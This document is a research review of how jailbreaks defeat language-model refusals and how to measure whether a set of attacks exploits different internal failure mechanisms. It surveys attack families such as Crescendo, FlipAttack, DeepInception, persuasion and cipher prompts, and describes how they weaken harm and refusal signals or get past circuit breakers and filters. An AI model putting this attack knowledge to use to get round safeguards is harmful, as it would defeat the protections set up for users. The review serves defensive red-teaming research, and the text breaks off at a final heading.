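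In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of steering and written reasoning in the distilled Llama model, using 100 harmful requests that it had refused. When they steered the model away from refusal, it complied with 39% of the requests if its original reasoning stayed in place, 70% if they removed that reasoning, and 94% if it wrote new reasoning under steering. With steering off, the model complied with 48% when given the new reasoning. The written reasoning can therefore partly determine whether the model complies, even without steering. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because the study doesn't report how often the model complied with neither reasoning nor steering.

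Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more sceptical that reasoning matters. In four models, a probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted the final refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, and the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. This conflicts less with Yamaguchi and colleagues' results than it seems, because Ri and colleagues averaged over many prompts, including ones with an obvious answer, while Yamaguchi and colleagues looked most closely at prompts whose outcome depended on the reasoning. Ri and colleagues also found that turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of prompts.

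Some models seem to fail at the end of their reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered this score, cut attack success below 10%. This intervention makes the study better evidence of a late failure than the probe scores alone would be.

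Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the reasoning short led to more refusals, while Yang and colleagues found that removing it led to fewer. The choice of prompts may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, so the original reasoning probably supported refusal. Yin and colleagues studied failures, in which the reasoning was more likely to end in compliance.

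Reasoning models may therefore have failure mechanisms that chat models lack. An attack could leave the refusal signal intact at the end of the prompt and still succeed by changing the reasoning or the switch from reasoning to answer. Measuring activations only at the last token of the prompt would miss this.

### Attacks spread over several messages

In a multi-turn attack, no single message needs to look harmful. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocuous requests and escalates. The model's activations formed a separate cluster when it received only the last message, but moved towards those of benign prompts when it also received earlier messages. *GRAF* (2025) also found that adding dialogue history moved harmful requests slightly closer to harmless ones.

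This looks like the pattern Chua and colleagues found for requests hidden in code, where the model's harm signal is missing. But the cause may differ, because much of the harm in a multi-turn attack lies in how the messages fit together. Long conversations might also shift activations whatever their purpose. A useful control would be to put a harmless conversation of the same length before a plain harmful request, then check whether the activations shift as far and whether the model still refuses.

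There is some evidence that a defence against single prompts doesn't cover multi-turn attacks. Crescendo got past circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the activations associated with harmful output. The study of Crescendo concludes that the defence doesn't carry over because the attack's activations differ too much from those of single-turn attacks. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector must consider the whole dialogue, since the intent may be split across messages. The mechanisms may also vary among multi-turn attacks, since *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* reported differences between methods.

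### A model and a deployed system

Companies rarely rely on the model's own refusals alone. Xu and colleagues sort defences into five groups by where they act:

- filters that screen the user's input
- safety instructions in the system prompt
- safety training of the model itself
- checks or changes while the model writes its answer
- filters that block or revise the finished answer

Input and output filters are often separate classifiers with their own weights and weaknesses. In a system that uses both, a successful attack has to get past the input filter, make the model comply, and produce an answer that the output filter allows. The failure then involves several components, so a count of failure mechanisms based only on the model's activations is incomplete.

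Suppose 1,000 prompts defeat a model through five mechanisms, but the system's filters stop all except 50, which share one mechanism. The prompts reveal five weaknesses in the model, but they show only one that an attacker can currently use against the whole system. If the 50 prompts get past the filters for three different reasons, the developers also have three faults to fix in the filters. The other four weaknesses still matter because a later attack might combine one of them with a way past the filters.

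Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers because developers can audit and upgrade them separately from the model. But their findings suggest that an attack that keeps the model from detecting harm may also work on a filter that represents text in much the same way. Building the filter from a dissimilar model might make such joint failures less common, although the study measured transfer between chat models, not between a model and its filter.

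An outsider testing a commercial product usually sees only the final reply. A refusal could come from the model or from a filter, so even many test results may reveal little about the model's internal mechanisms. The developer can record what each component did with each prompt, and so can tell whether the same component stopped two failed attacks.

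## How can the internal diversity of an attack set be measured?

To measure internal diversity, a researcher needs a way to compare what two successful attacks do inside a model and a way to combine many such comparisons into one number. At least four methods could be used for the comparison, each based on a different sense of "the same mechanism".

| Measure | Two attacks are similar if | What similar attacks share |
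| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between activation changes | They move the activations in the same direction | A change at the chosen layer and token, such as a weaker refusal signal |
| Overlap of sparse-autoencoder features | They activate the same features | Patterns that a person can often interpret, such as a persona or a topic |
| Overlap of important components | They rely on the same attention heads or other parts of the model | Part of the route from the prompt to the answer |
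| Intervention profile | The same edits to the model stop both | A step that both attacks need |

### Distances between activation changes

The simplest measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two attacks' jailbreak vectors, or between the changes that two individual prompts cause.

Comparing the model's activations under two attacks just before the reply mostly shows whether the attacks have the same final effect. Comparing them at the end of the request can show whether the attacks share an earlier step, such as a loss of the harmfulness signal. At either position, the activations reflect both what made the attack work and everything else the prompt changed, including its language, length and style. Two persona prompts might produce similar activations only because both contain a persona, even if the persona did nothing to help one of them succeed.

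### Overlap of features

A sparse autoencoder gives a list of active features for each prompt. The usual measure of overlap between two lists is the Jaccard index:

J = features on both lists / features on either list

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this measure to adversarial suffixes optimised on different models. The suffixes had an average overlap of 0.36 with each other and 0.09 with random text. The paper concludes that attacks converge on a shared set of features. But in its appendix, the random texts overlapped with each other about as much as the suffixes did, so the 0.36 may only mean that the suffixes are the same kind of text.

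Researchers already use features to measure the diversity of training data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define feature activation coverage as:

coverage = relevant features active in the dataset / relevant features active in a large reference set

Coverage is the share of a reference set's task-relevant features that a dataset also activates. A language model decides which features are relevant. If the reference set activates 200 relevant features and the dataset activates 120 of them, coverage is 60%. When Li and colleagues trained models to detect toxic text, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with performance, while measures of word, syntax and embedding diversity correlated only weakly with it. They also varied coverage directly by generating examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the missing features. Performance rose with coverage even when the number of examples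 stayed at 200, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data.

Two related studies also choose training data this way. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) selects varied instructions and reports that models trained on them outperformed those trained on data chosen by other methods. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) selects images, but takes the features from a separate image encoder, so its measure doesn't depend on how the model being trained processes the images.

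None of these studies measures the diversity of attacks. A red team could adapt coverage to attacks by counting the features that its successful prompts activate, but many features represent topics. For example, one of Li and colleagues' features responds to questions about robbery and another to questions about cheating on tests. A red team that used one persona to ask about 100 crimes might therefore activate many features while exploiting a single mechanism. Counting only the features that differ between each attack and a plain version of the same request would remove much of this effect. Li and colleagues also warn that features from one layer may be insufficient for behaviour that depends on several layers, as a failure mechanism often does.

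### Overlap of components

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared which parts of a model different attacks activate. A mixture-of-experts model has many small subnetworks, called experts, in each layer, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. For each attack, the researchers looked for experts that were active more often on successful jailbreaks than on the refused plain versions of the same requests.

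Liang and colleagues compared the experts involved in three attacks on OLMoE, a small open model with 1,024 experts. The attacks were FlipAttack, which disrupts the request at the character level; DeepInception, which uses nested stories; and persuasion. The overlap between the attacks' experts was 0.31 to 0.38, and they estimated that chance would produce an overlap of about 0.07.

The chance figure of 0.07 is calculated as if every expert were equally likely to be selected. But within training batches, 86% to 96% of the selected experts were in the first four layers, which contain only 256 experts. Two random sets of 128 experts with that concentration would overlap by roughly 0.25 to 0.3, not much less than the attacks did. Selections averaged over many batches were spread evenly across the layers, so 0.07 would be about right for them. Liang and colleagues don't make clear which selections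 they compared, so the attacks may have much less in common than one would conclude from the comparison with 0.07.

Even a reliable measure of overlap may be weak evidence of whether two mechanisms are interchangeable. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this on ordinary tasks, such as addition and remembering which object is in which box. They made several versions of each task, found a circuit for each version (a small set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour), and checked whether each circuit also worked on the other versions.

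| Result for a pair of circuits | Pairs | Median overlap of connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each works on the other version | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one works on the other version | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither works on the other version | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap was lower when neither circuit in a pair transferred, although there were only seven such pairs. It didn't distinguish pairs whose circuits transferred both ways from pairs with transfer in only one direction.

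Rai and colleagues also computed one circuit from a mixture of two tasks that use different mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits for addition and the box task each failed on the other task, but the combined circuit reproduced both behaviours about as well as the separate ones. A single circuit that accounts for a whole attack set is therefore weak evidence that the set exploits a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping examples by the connections that matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group and testing it on the other groups. This would suit jailbreaks well, since it doesn't assume that every prompt in an attack family works the same way.

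### Intervention profiles

An intervention profile records which edits to the model stop each attack. The researcher starts with attacks that succeed, applies an edit such as an ablation or a steering vector, and measures the share that no longer work. Here is an invented example:

| Attack | Restore the refusal signal | Restore the harmfulness signal | Remove the persona signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
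| Persona prompt | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Fictional scene | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Request in cipher | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The persona prompt and the fictional scene depend on the same things. The cipher attack depends on the model failing to recognise harm, and removing the persona signal does not affect the cipher attack.

Distances between activations can't show which internal change made an attack work, because activations differ in many ways that don't affect the reply. A small difference may be what made the attack work, even if a larger one reflects only the prompt's style. Researchers can test a specific difference by changing it inside the model and checking whether the reply changes. If restoring the harmfulness signal stops the cipher attack and a random edit of the same size does not, that is good evidence that the attack depended on losing the signal.

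The measured diversity depends heavily on the choice of edits. Restoring the refusal signal stops all three attacks in the example, so a profile with only that column would show one mechanism. The column also makes attacks look more alike when the whole table is compared. The cosine similarity between the persona and cipher profiles is 0.61 with all three columns but 0.12 without the refusal column. To distinguish mechanisms, most of the edits have to act on steps before the final loss of refusal.

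The steering experiment by Ball and colleagues is the closest precedent because it measured whether each jailbreak's vector stopped the other jailbreaks. But every vector pushed the model back towards refusal, so the experiment resembles several versions of the refusal column.

Repairs to a model can also serve as edits. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes a test that fine-tunes a model to refuse the attacks from one red-teaming method and then tries attacks from other methods. Liang and colleagues ran a more selective version, in which they retrained mainly the experts linked to one attack. These are the shares of attacks that then received a harmless reply:

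| Model | Repaired against | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | Nothing | 47% | 10% | 24% |
| OLMoE | FlipAttack | 100% | 18% | 20% |
| OLMoE | DeepInception | 38% | 100% | 16% |
| OLMoE | Persuasion | 39% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | Nothing | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Qwen3 30B | FlipAttack | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| Qwen3 30B | DeepInception | 2% | 100% | 19% |
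| Qwen3 30B | Persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% |

Of the 12 results in this table for attacks that a repair didn't target, 6 improved and 6 got worse, and only 2 improved by more than 10 percentage points. Liang and colleagues nevertheless report consistent improvements on such attacks. The transfer could also be one-sided. In OLMoE, the repair against persuasion helped a lot against DeepInception, but the repair against DeepInception didn't help against persuasion. An overlap score couldn't have shown this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

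Poor transfer doesn't prove that attacks use different mechanisms, since fine-tuning may teach a model to refuse a familiar format. Good transfer can also be misleading. When Liang and colleagues retrained randomly chosen experts in OLMoE on DeepInception, the model also resisted 99% of FlipAttack prompts and 84% of persuasion prompts. A profile based on this repair would suggest one shared mechanism, but the model had also started refusing 84% of a set of safe requests that only sounded sensitive. Every edit therefore needs to be tested on harmless requests and compared with a random edit.

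An edit can also miss a cause when an attack has more than one way to succeed. If a prompt uses both a persona and an unusual format, and either would be enough, removing only one will not stop the attack. Both entries in the profile would then be 0 even though both factors matter, and the researcher would have to remove them together to detect their effect.

### The effective number of mechanisms

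Each of these measures can produce a similarity matrix, which is a table of the similarity between every pair of attacks, with 1s on the diagonal. The matrix for n attacks has n eigenvalues, which add up to n and show how much of that total lies along each independent pattern. If the attacks are all identical, one eigenvalue is n and the rest are 0. If they have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1.

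The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ into an effective number of mechanisms:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

It equals 1 for identical attacks and n for completely dissimilar ones. The Vendi score, which *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapted from measures of species diversity in ecology, has the same limits. It first divides each eigenvalue by n to get shares p₁ to pₙ that add up to 1:

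Vendi score = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ))

A score of 5 means the set is as diverse as five completely dissimilar items. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of versions that give more or less weight to common items. The order-2 version is the same as the participation ratio.

Suppose any two of four attacks have a text similarity of 0.1. Inside the model, the attacks form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.95 within each pair and 0.1 between attacks from different pairs.

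| Similarity matrix | Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 1.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4² / 4.12 = 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Internal | 2.15, 1.75, 0.05, 0.05 | 4² / 7.69 = 2.1 | 2.2 |

The text suggests about four different attacks, while the activations suggest about two mechanisms.

The participation ratio depends on the baseline used to compute the similarities between attacks. If all the jailbreak vectors share a baseline, unrelated attacks can have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Thirteen such attacks would have a participation ratio of only 3.25, and adding more unrelated attacks could never raise it above 4. Subtracting the average over all the attacks instead would give 12, which is roughly correct. But if all 13 attacks made the same change apart from small random differences, subtracting the average would leave only those differences, and the ratio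 would again be about 12. If a researcher reports only one baseline, that choice could therefore determine whether they find few mechanisms or many.

These scores also give little weight to rare mechanisms. Suppose 970 of 1,000 prompts use one mechanism and three unrelated mechanisms account for 10 prompts each. The participation ratio is 1.06 and the Vendi score is 1.18, although the red team has found four weaknesses. Giving each attack family equal weight would help if the rare mechanisms belong to separate families. Otherwise, the researcher would need to group the prompts by mechanism and report the size of each group.

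Both scores also count two attacks as one item when they move the activations in exactly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −1), because one direction can describe both. Attacks can affect harm recognition in opposite ways, so the researcher should check for negative similarities before trusting the total.

The diversity score also needs a margin of error. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of websites made with AI coding tools, found an order-2 score of 12.0 for 73 designs, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 15.0. It avoided the usual bootstrap, which draws a new sample of 73 with replacement, because such a sample would contain only about 46 different designs on average, and the repeats would make the set look less diverse. The study also got scores from 12.0 to 16.3 depending on how much of each page it compared, so the choice of what to measure can matter as much as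 sampling error.

Computing time is a smaller problem. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that the time to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of items, so a set twice as large takes about eight times as long. The participation ratio is quicker to compute because the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared matrix entries, so the eigenvalues themselves aren't needed.

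### Does text distance predict internal distance?

The most direct test of whether differently worded attacks exploit different failures is to measure both kinds of distance on the same prompts:

1. Apply several attack families to the same harmful requests and keep the prompts that succeed against one model.
2. Compute the text distance and the internal distance for every pair of prompts.
3. Average the distances for each pair of families, and calculate the rank correlation between the text averages and the internal averages.
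4. Shuffle the family labels in one of the two tables many times, and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one.

Neuroscientists call the comparison of two distance tables representational similarity analysis. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used it to compare language-model embeddings of image captions with brain activity, and shuffled the labels 1,000 times to test significance. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which is closer to the test needed here, correlated word similarities in each layer of a language model's hidden states with word similarities in separate embedding models.

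No published study appears to have run this test on jailbreaks, so the title question has no direct answer yet. *JailbreakLens* (2024) only correlated two internal measures with each other. Running the test would require only an open model and existing attack collections.

The shuffling has to keep each family together because pairs of prompts are not independent. A set of 100 prompts has 4,950 pairs, which an ordinary significance test would treat as separate observations. Prompts from one family also share a template, so a few families could produce a strong correlation that is weak evidence about attacks in general. Four families allow only 24 orderings of the labels, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.04. Seven families allow 5,040 orderings.

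A high correlation would mean that text distance ranks pairs of families in roughly the right order, but a text-based count of mechanisms could still be wrong. If four attacks had text similarities near 0.1 and internal similarities near 0.9, the two rankings could agree perfectly while the effective numbers were about 3.9 and 1.2. In the earlier example with two pairs, the correlation is undefined because all the text similarities are equal. The researcher should therefore report the correlation and both effective numbers.

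A low correlation could simply mean that the internal distances are noisy. To check, the researcher could split the requests in half, compute the distances separately from each half, and see how well the two sets agree. The caption study similarly calculated a noise ceiling, an estimate of how high the correlation could be given the differences between participants.

### Choices that can change the result

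The choice of layer may affect measured diversity the most. Early layers still represent much of the prompt's wording, so internal distances between attacks will tend to agree with text distances. In the last layers, successful attacks look alike because they all have to lead to an answer. The jailbreaks that Wagle and colleagues plotted, for example, looked harmless at layer 5 but harmful at layer 15. A researcher who chose the layer after seeing the results could conclude either that the attacks are diverse or that they are alike, so it is better to report all the layers or choose one in advance.

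The token position also determines which step the test examines, and it can be in the reply instead of the prompt. *TERM* (2026) averaged the changes that one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B made over the first eight steps of the reply. In its plots, jailbreak families were spread over several regions and overlapped with benign prompts, whereas Xu and colleagues found all the jailbreaks in one region of a deep layer. *TERM*'s plots also changed with the set of benign prompts used for comparison, and the paper presents them only as qualitative evidence.

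Prompt length can create a false correlation, because extra text may increase both distances without changing why the attack works. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that an attacker could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, and introduced a penalty for long prompts. To reduce this problem in the correlation test, a researcher could compare prompts of similar length or adjust statistically for length.

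Failed attacks are probably the most useful control. The researcher can repeat the test on refused prompts from the same attack families. If text and internal distances correlate as strongly for these prompts as for successful ones, the correlation mostly shows that activations represent wording. A stronger correlation among the successful prompts would suggest that wording is related to how the attacks work. Some attack families almost never fail, so they would have to be left out or replaced with weakened versions.

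Intervention profiles avoid several of these problems. Two prompts with similar wording won't necessarily have similar profiles, and there is no baseline activation to subtract. However, they require more computation because the model has to generate a new reply for each combination of prompt and edit. With 1,000 prompts and 20 edits, there are 20,000 replies to generate and judge. A practical compromise would be to compute distances for every prompt but intervention profiles only for a sample from each family.

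### Scoring a model from its hidden states

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that activations can replace some ordinary red-team testing, though it doesn't measure the diversity of attacks. The method runs models on recorded conversations and reads their activations just before each reply, without generating any text. The conversations included benign ones, jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, and copies of the jailbreaks in which a refusal replaced the model's reply.

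As each conversation continues, the activations trace a path. At every step, Lin and colleagues measured the angle between the path and the direction leading away from benign activations. They then compared the angles for two kinds of conversation with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. A model's safety score is the average of two ratios:

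- the separation of jailbreaks from benign conversations, divided by the separation of plain harmful requests from benign conversations
- the lowest separation between jailbreaks and refusals at any stage, divided by the highest

Lin and colleagues report tests on more than 40 models and 20 red-teaming strategies. The scores ranked models in much the same order as ordinary red teaming, using less than 1% of the tokens and running time. The two rankings agreed most closely within small groups of models and somewhat less in larger groups. There were clear exceptions. Llama 3 8B, for example, had some of the lowest ratios, which should indicate poor safety, but it did well on nearly all the red-teaming tests.

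The rankings were moderately stable when the data changed. Their average correlation was 0.72 across different collections of jailbreaks and 0.70 across different collections of benign conversations. Rankings from different numbers of conversations had correlations of about 0.8.

*N-GLARE* combines all the jailbreaks into one distribution and gives each model a single score. A set of attacks that all use one mechanism could therefore produce the same score as a set that uses ten. Keeping the attack families separate would not fully solve this, because the angle measures how directly a path leads away from benign activations, not where it goes. Two attacks with the same angle could end up in unrelated parts of the activation space.

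## Should internal diversity replace text diversity in red teaming?

A red team that can measure internal diversity could stop measuring text diversity and look only for prompts that exploit as many failure mechanisms as possible. Whether it should do so depends partly on its purpose. Finding 100 prompts that exploit the same weakness wastes effort if the team wants a list of weaknesses, but those prompts may still be useful as training data.

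### The argument for replacement

Many prompts in a set chosen for varied wording can exploit the same weakness, and this distorts tests of defences. Suppose 1,000 prompts all work against a model, 900 through one mechanism and 25 through each of four others. A defence that blocks only the most common mechanism cuts attack success from 100% to 10%. If each mechanism had equal weight, success would fall only to 80%, because four of the five still work.

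The 10% figure is accurate if real attackers use the mechanisms in the same proportions as the red team. That is unlikely to last, since attackers can switch to whatever still works. The figure is also less precise than it looks, because the usual margin of error of about 2 percentage points assumes 1,000 independent tests, and tests that cover only five mechanisms aren't independent.

Selecting prompts by text can also discard a prompt that resembles an earlier one but works differently inside the model. PAIR and persuasion prompts seem to be related in this way.

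Li, Wu and colleagues' results on toxic-text detection are some evidence that internal measures are better for choosing training data, but these results may not apply to resisting attacks, which is a different task.

### What a red team would lose

Measuring internal diversity requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial products usually don't have. These testers could measure an open model instead, but an attack can work differently even in two closely related models.

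Developers can measure the internal diversity of a set of attacks because they have the model's weights, but the result may change whenever they retrain the model. Internal diversity is therefore useful for studying a particular model, but a poor standard for comparing attack collections.

An internal measure can also miss a mechanism. A sparse autoencoder counts only the features it has learned, and an intervention profile separates only attacks that the chosen edits affect differently. If two attacks depend on steps that the measure doesn't represent, they may look identical, and the team might discard one as a duplicate. A text measure would keep both if their wording differed enough.

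Any diversity measure becomes less reliable when developers train an attacker to raise it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (*DiveR-CT*, 2025) found this problem in the curiosity-driven attacker of Hong and colleagues, which was rewarded for writing prompts with low average similarity to all its earlier ones. As the history grew, each new prompt changed the average less, so the attacker could keep repeating an unusual prompt and still be rewarded. Zhao, Xu and colleagues instead compared each prompt with the 16 most similar earlier prompts, so repeating a prompt immediately lowered the reward.

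An attacker could exploit an internal measure in a similar way, by adding material that shifts the activations but has nothing to do with why the attack works. Intervention profiles would be harder to exploit like this, because irrelevant material shouldn't change which edits stop the attack.

Text variety also matters independently of internal diversity. A red team needs to know which harmful subjects a model will help with, and whether it behaves safely in the languages and phrasings that people use. One persona might get answers about fraud but not about weapons, and measuring only internal mechanisms would miss this difference. Filters outside the model may catch one wording of an attack and miss another, even if both have the same effect on the model.

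### Neuron coverage as a precedent

Software engineers have already tried to judge tests of neural networks by what happens inside the network. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, adapted this idea to neural networks. They counted a neuron, which is a single computing unit in the network, as activated if its output exceeded a chosen threshold:

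neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

If a network has ten neurons, and one image activates neurons 1 to 4 and another activates neurons 3 to 6, the two images together cover 60% of the neurons. Ordinary code coverage was of little use because, in most of the networks tested, a single random input ran all the code while activating less than 10% of the neurons.

DeepXplore alters inputs to raise neuron coverage and make similar networks disagree. If one self-driving network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image. Pei and colleagues included coverage because they worried that searching only for disagreements might find "different manifestations of the same underlying root cause". Text diversity in red teaming raises a very similar worry.

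DeepXplore tested 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons and found thousands of errors. Its inputs had 34.4% higher coverage than the same number of random inputs and 33.2% higher than inputs from standard adversarial attacks. Retraining on its inputs improved accuracy by up to 3% compared with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

None of this shows that coverage was responsible, since DeepXplore also searched directly for errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) made this objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short paper with preliminary experiments. They found that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs are very sparse there. They concluded that earlier studies probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because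 coverage was high.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger test. They took two standard algorithms that make small changes to images to cause errors, and added a term that spreads activity across more neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight models, which recognised digits and objects or steered a car. They then checked how coverage correlated with three properties of a good test suite:

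| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes many errors | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

In about half the results, higher coverage went with fewer errors. Some of this may come from the design, because an algorithm that has to spread activity across neurons has less freedom to cause errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't claim it is useless. A red team that trained an attacker to maximise internal diversity would be making coverage the goal.

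### Coverage criteria in language models

More recent studies have applied coverage to language models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either altered texts that caused errors or altered texts that didn't. The alterations were small, such as typos and synonyms.

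The texts that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the others. One criterion counts neurons whose output goes outside its range on the training data. In models with Llama 2's type of architecture, harmless changes to the text raised coverage on this criterion by 21.6 points, and changes that caused errors raised it by 22.1. Almost all of the apparent sensitivity to errors was therefore sensitivity to new text. For the same reason, studies of jailbreaks need failed attacks as a control.

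Coverage was better at detecting repetition. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with sets of slightly altered copies of a few texts. Coverage ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for text generation. But an ordinary text measure would detect near-copies too, so the result doesn't show what looking inside the model adds.

They also used coverage to guide a search for errors. Of 10,000 randomly altered texts, 1,589 caused errors. When the search kept altering texts that had raised any of three coverage scores, the number rose 29% to 2,045. Using only the original neuron coverage made almost no difference, with 1,604 errors. The 29% increase is more encouraging than the results of Harel-Canada and colleagues, perhaps because the search used coverage only to choose which texts to alter further, so raising coverage didn't conflict with causing errors.

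Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, studied jailbreaks instead of typos. They gave Llama 2 7B four kinds of prompts, 200 of each: ordinary questions, paraphrases of them, plain harmful requests, and harmful requests with GCG suffixes. The ordinary questions and their paraphrases shared a cluster in every layer. The plain harmful requests and the GCG attacks started in one cluster but separated in later layers.

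This suggests that activations can reveal when two prompts differ only in wording, which would help a team remove duplicates. But the experiment included only one attack family, so the clusters may separate prompts by outcome, and they can't show whether activations also distinguish failure mechanisms.

Recording everything also takes a lot of storage. In the study, hidden states for 8,000 queries took up 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per query. A red team could avoid most of this by saving only a few layers and token positions, since a single activation in a model of this size has 4,096 numbers and takes up about 8 kilobytes.

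Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most neuron activity is unrelated to safety and adds noise to coverage scores. They ran a small set of harmful prompts through a model and found the directions along which the activations varied most. They then scored a set of test prompts by how much of the range along these directions, and combinations of them, it covered. They wanted the score to rise with working jailbreaks but not with paraphrases or harmless prompts. They report that their criteria met these aims and neuron-level criteria did not.

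The scores also rose when the prompts covered more risk categories. That is useful, but the directions may mostly represent subjects such as fraud or violence, since harmful prompts obviously differ in subject. The scores would then be closer to a measure of topic diversity than to a count of failure mechanisms. Also, a mechanism that none of the initial prompts triggered might have no direction of its own.

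Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the score from Neural Coverage, a leading internal criterion, can fall when a team adds tests and can depend on the order of the tests. Ren and colleagues found in their experiments that it fell when they added either kind of altered text.

The participation ratio can also fall when an attacker finds more prompts that use a common mechanism, because it gives little weight to rare ones. An attacker trained to raise this score would therefore have an incentive to ignore working attacks.

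The comparison with neuron coverage is only partly fair to internal diversity. Neuron coverage counts any activity a test produces, while internal diversity is meant to count only the changes that make attacks succeed. The poor results for neuron coverage therefore cast the most doubt on measures that simply count active features, and the least on intervention profiles, which test whether a change affected the attack's success.

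### The effect of varied attacks on safety training

One of the main practical reasons to want diverse attacks is to get better training data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested whether diverse attacks help in this way by collecting successful prompts from three automated attackers and pairing them with refusals. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2-based chat model on each collection, mixed with two ordinary instructions for every attack. Their own attacker, DiveR-CT, only had to make the target's replies harmful enough to pass a threshold, so it had more freedom to vary its prompts.

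| Attacker | Attack success | Word diversity | Embedding diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for harm only | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| DiveR-CT | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 |

On three public collections of red-teaming prompts, the models trained on DiveR-CT's attacks were the safest, followed by those trained on the curiosity-driven attacks. The models trained on attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning did worst, even though those attacks had the highest success rate. Success rate alone was therefore a poor guide to how useful attacks were for training.

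Its poor result is unsurprising, because its prompts were nearly identical. The other two attackers make a better comparison, since they succeeded about equally often. They were similarly diverse on the two measures in the table, but on a Vendi score based on shared word sequences, the curiosity-driven attacker scored 0.559 and DiveR-CT scored 0.964. Diversity may not explain the benefit, though, because DiveR-CT also used more persuasive tactics, such as requests for humour or satire, which may have made better training examples regardless of diversity. A GPT-2 model is also a weak basis for conclusions about current models.

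A stricter test is to train a model on some attack families and test it on others. Results are mixed. When Liang and colleagues retrained models against one attack, half of the results for the other attacks got worse. In the experiments with HARC, ordinary refusal training increased the effectiveness of an attack that hides requests in code. These studies show that resistance to familiar attacks is a poor predictor of resistance to new ones. They didn't vary the diversity of the training set, so they can't show whether 200 prompts from five families protect a model better than 200 from one.

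More diverse attacks aren't necessarily more successful. *STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for new attack strategies in the activation space of the attacker's own model. The average embedding distance between its strategies was 0.51, compared with 0.32 for AutoDAN-Turbo. Starting with 100 example strategies instead of 20 raised the average distance from 0.18 to 0.50, but the success rate against Llama 2 7B only rose from 76% to 77%.

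STAR uses activations, but it doesn't measure internal diversity in the target. It searches in a different model, and Liu and colleagues calculated diversity from embeddings of the strategies' text. The new strategies could therefore exploit many mechanisms in the target or only a few.

### Using both measures

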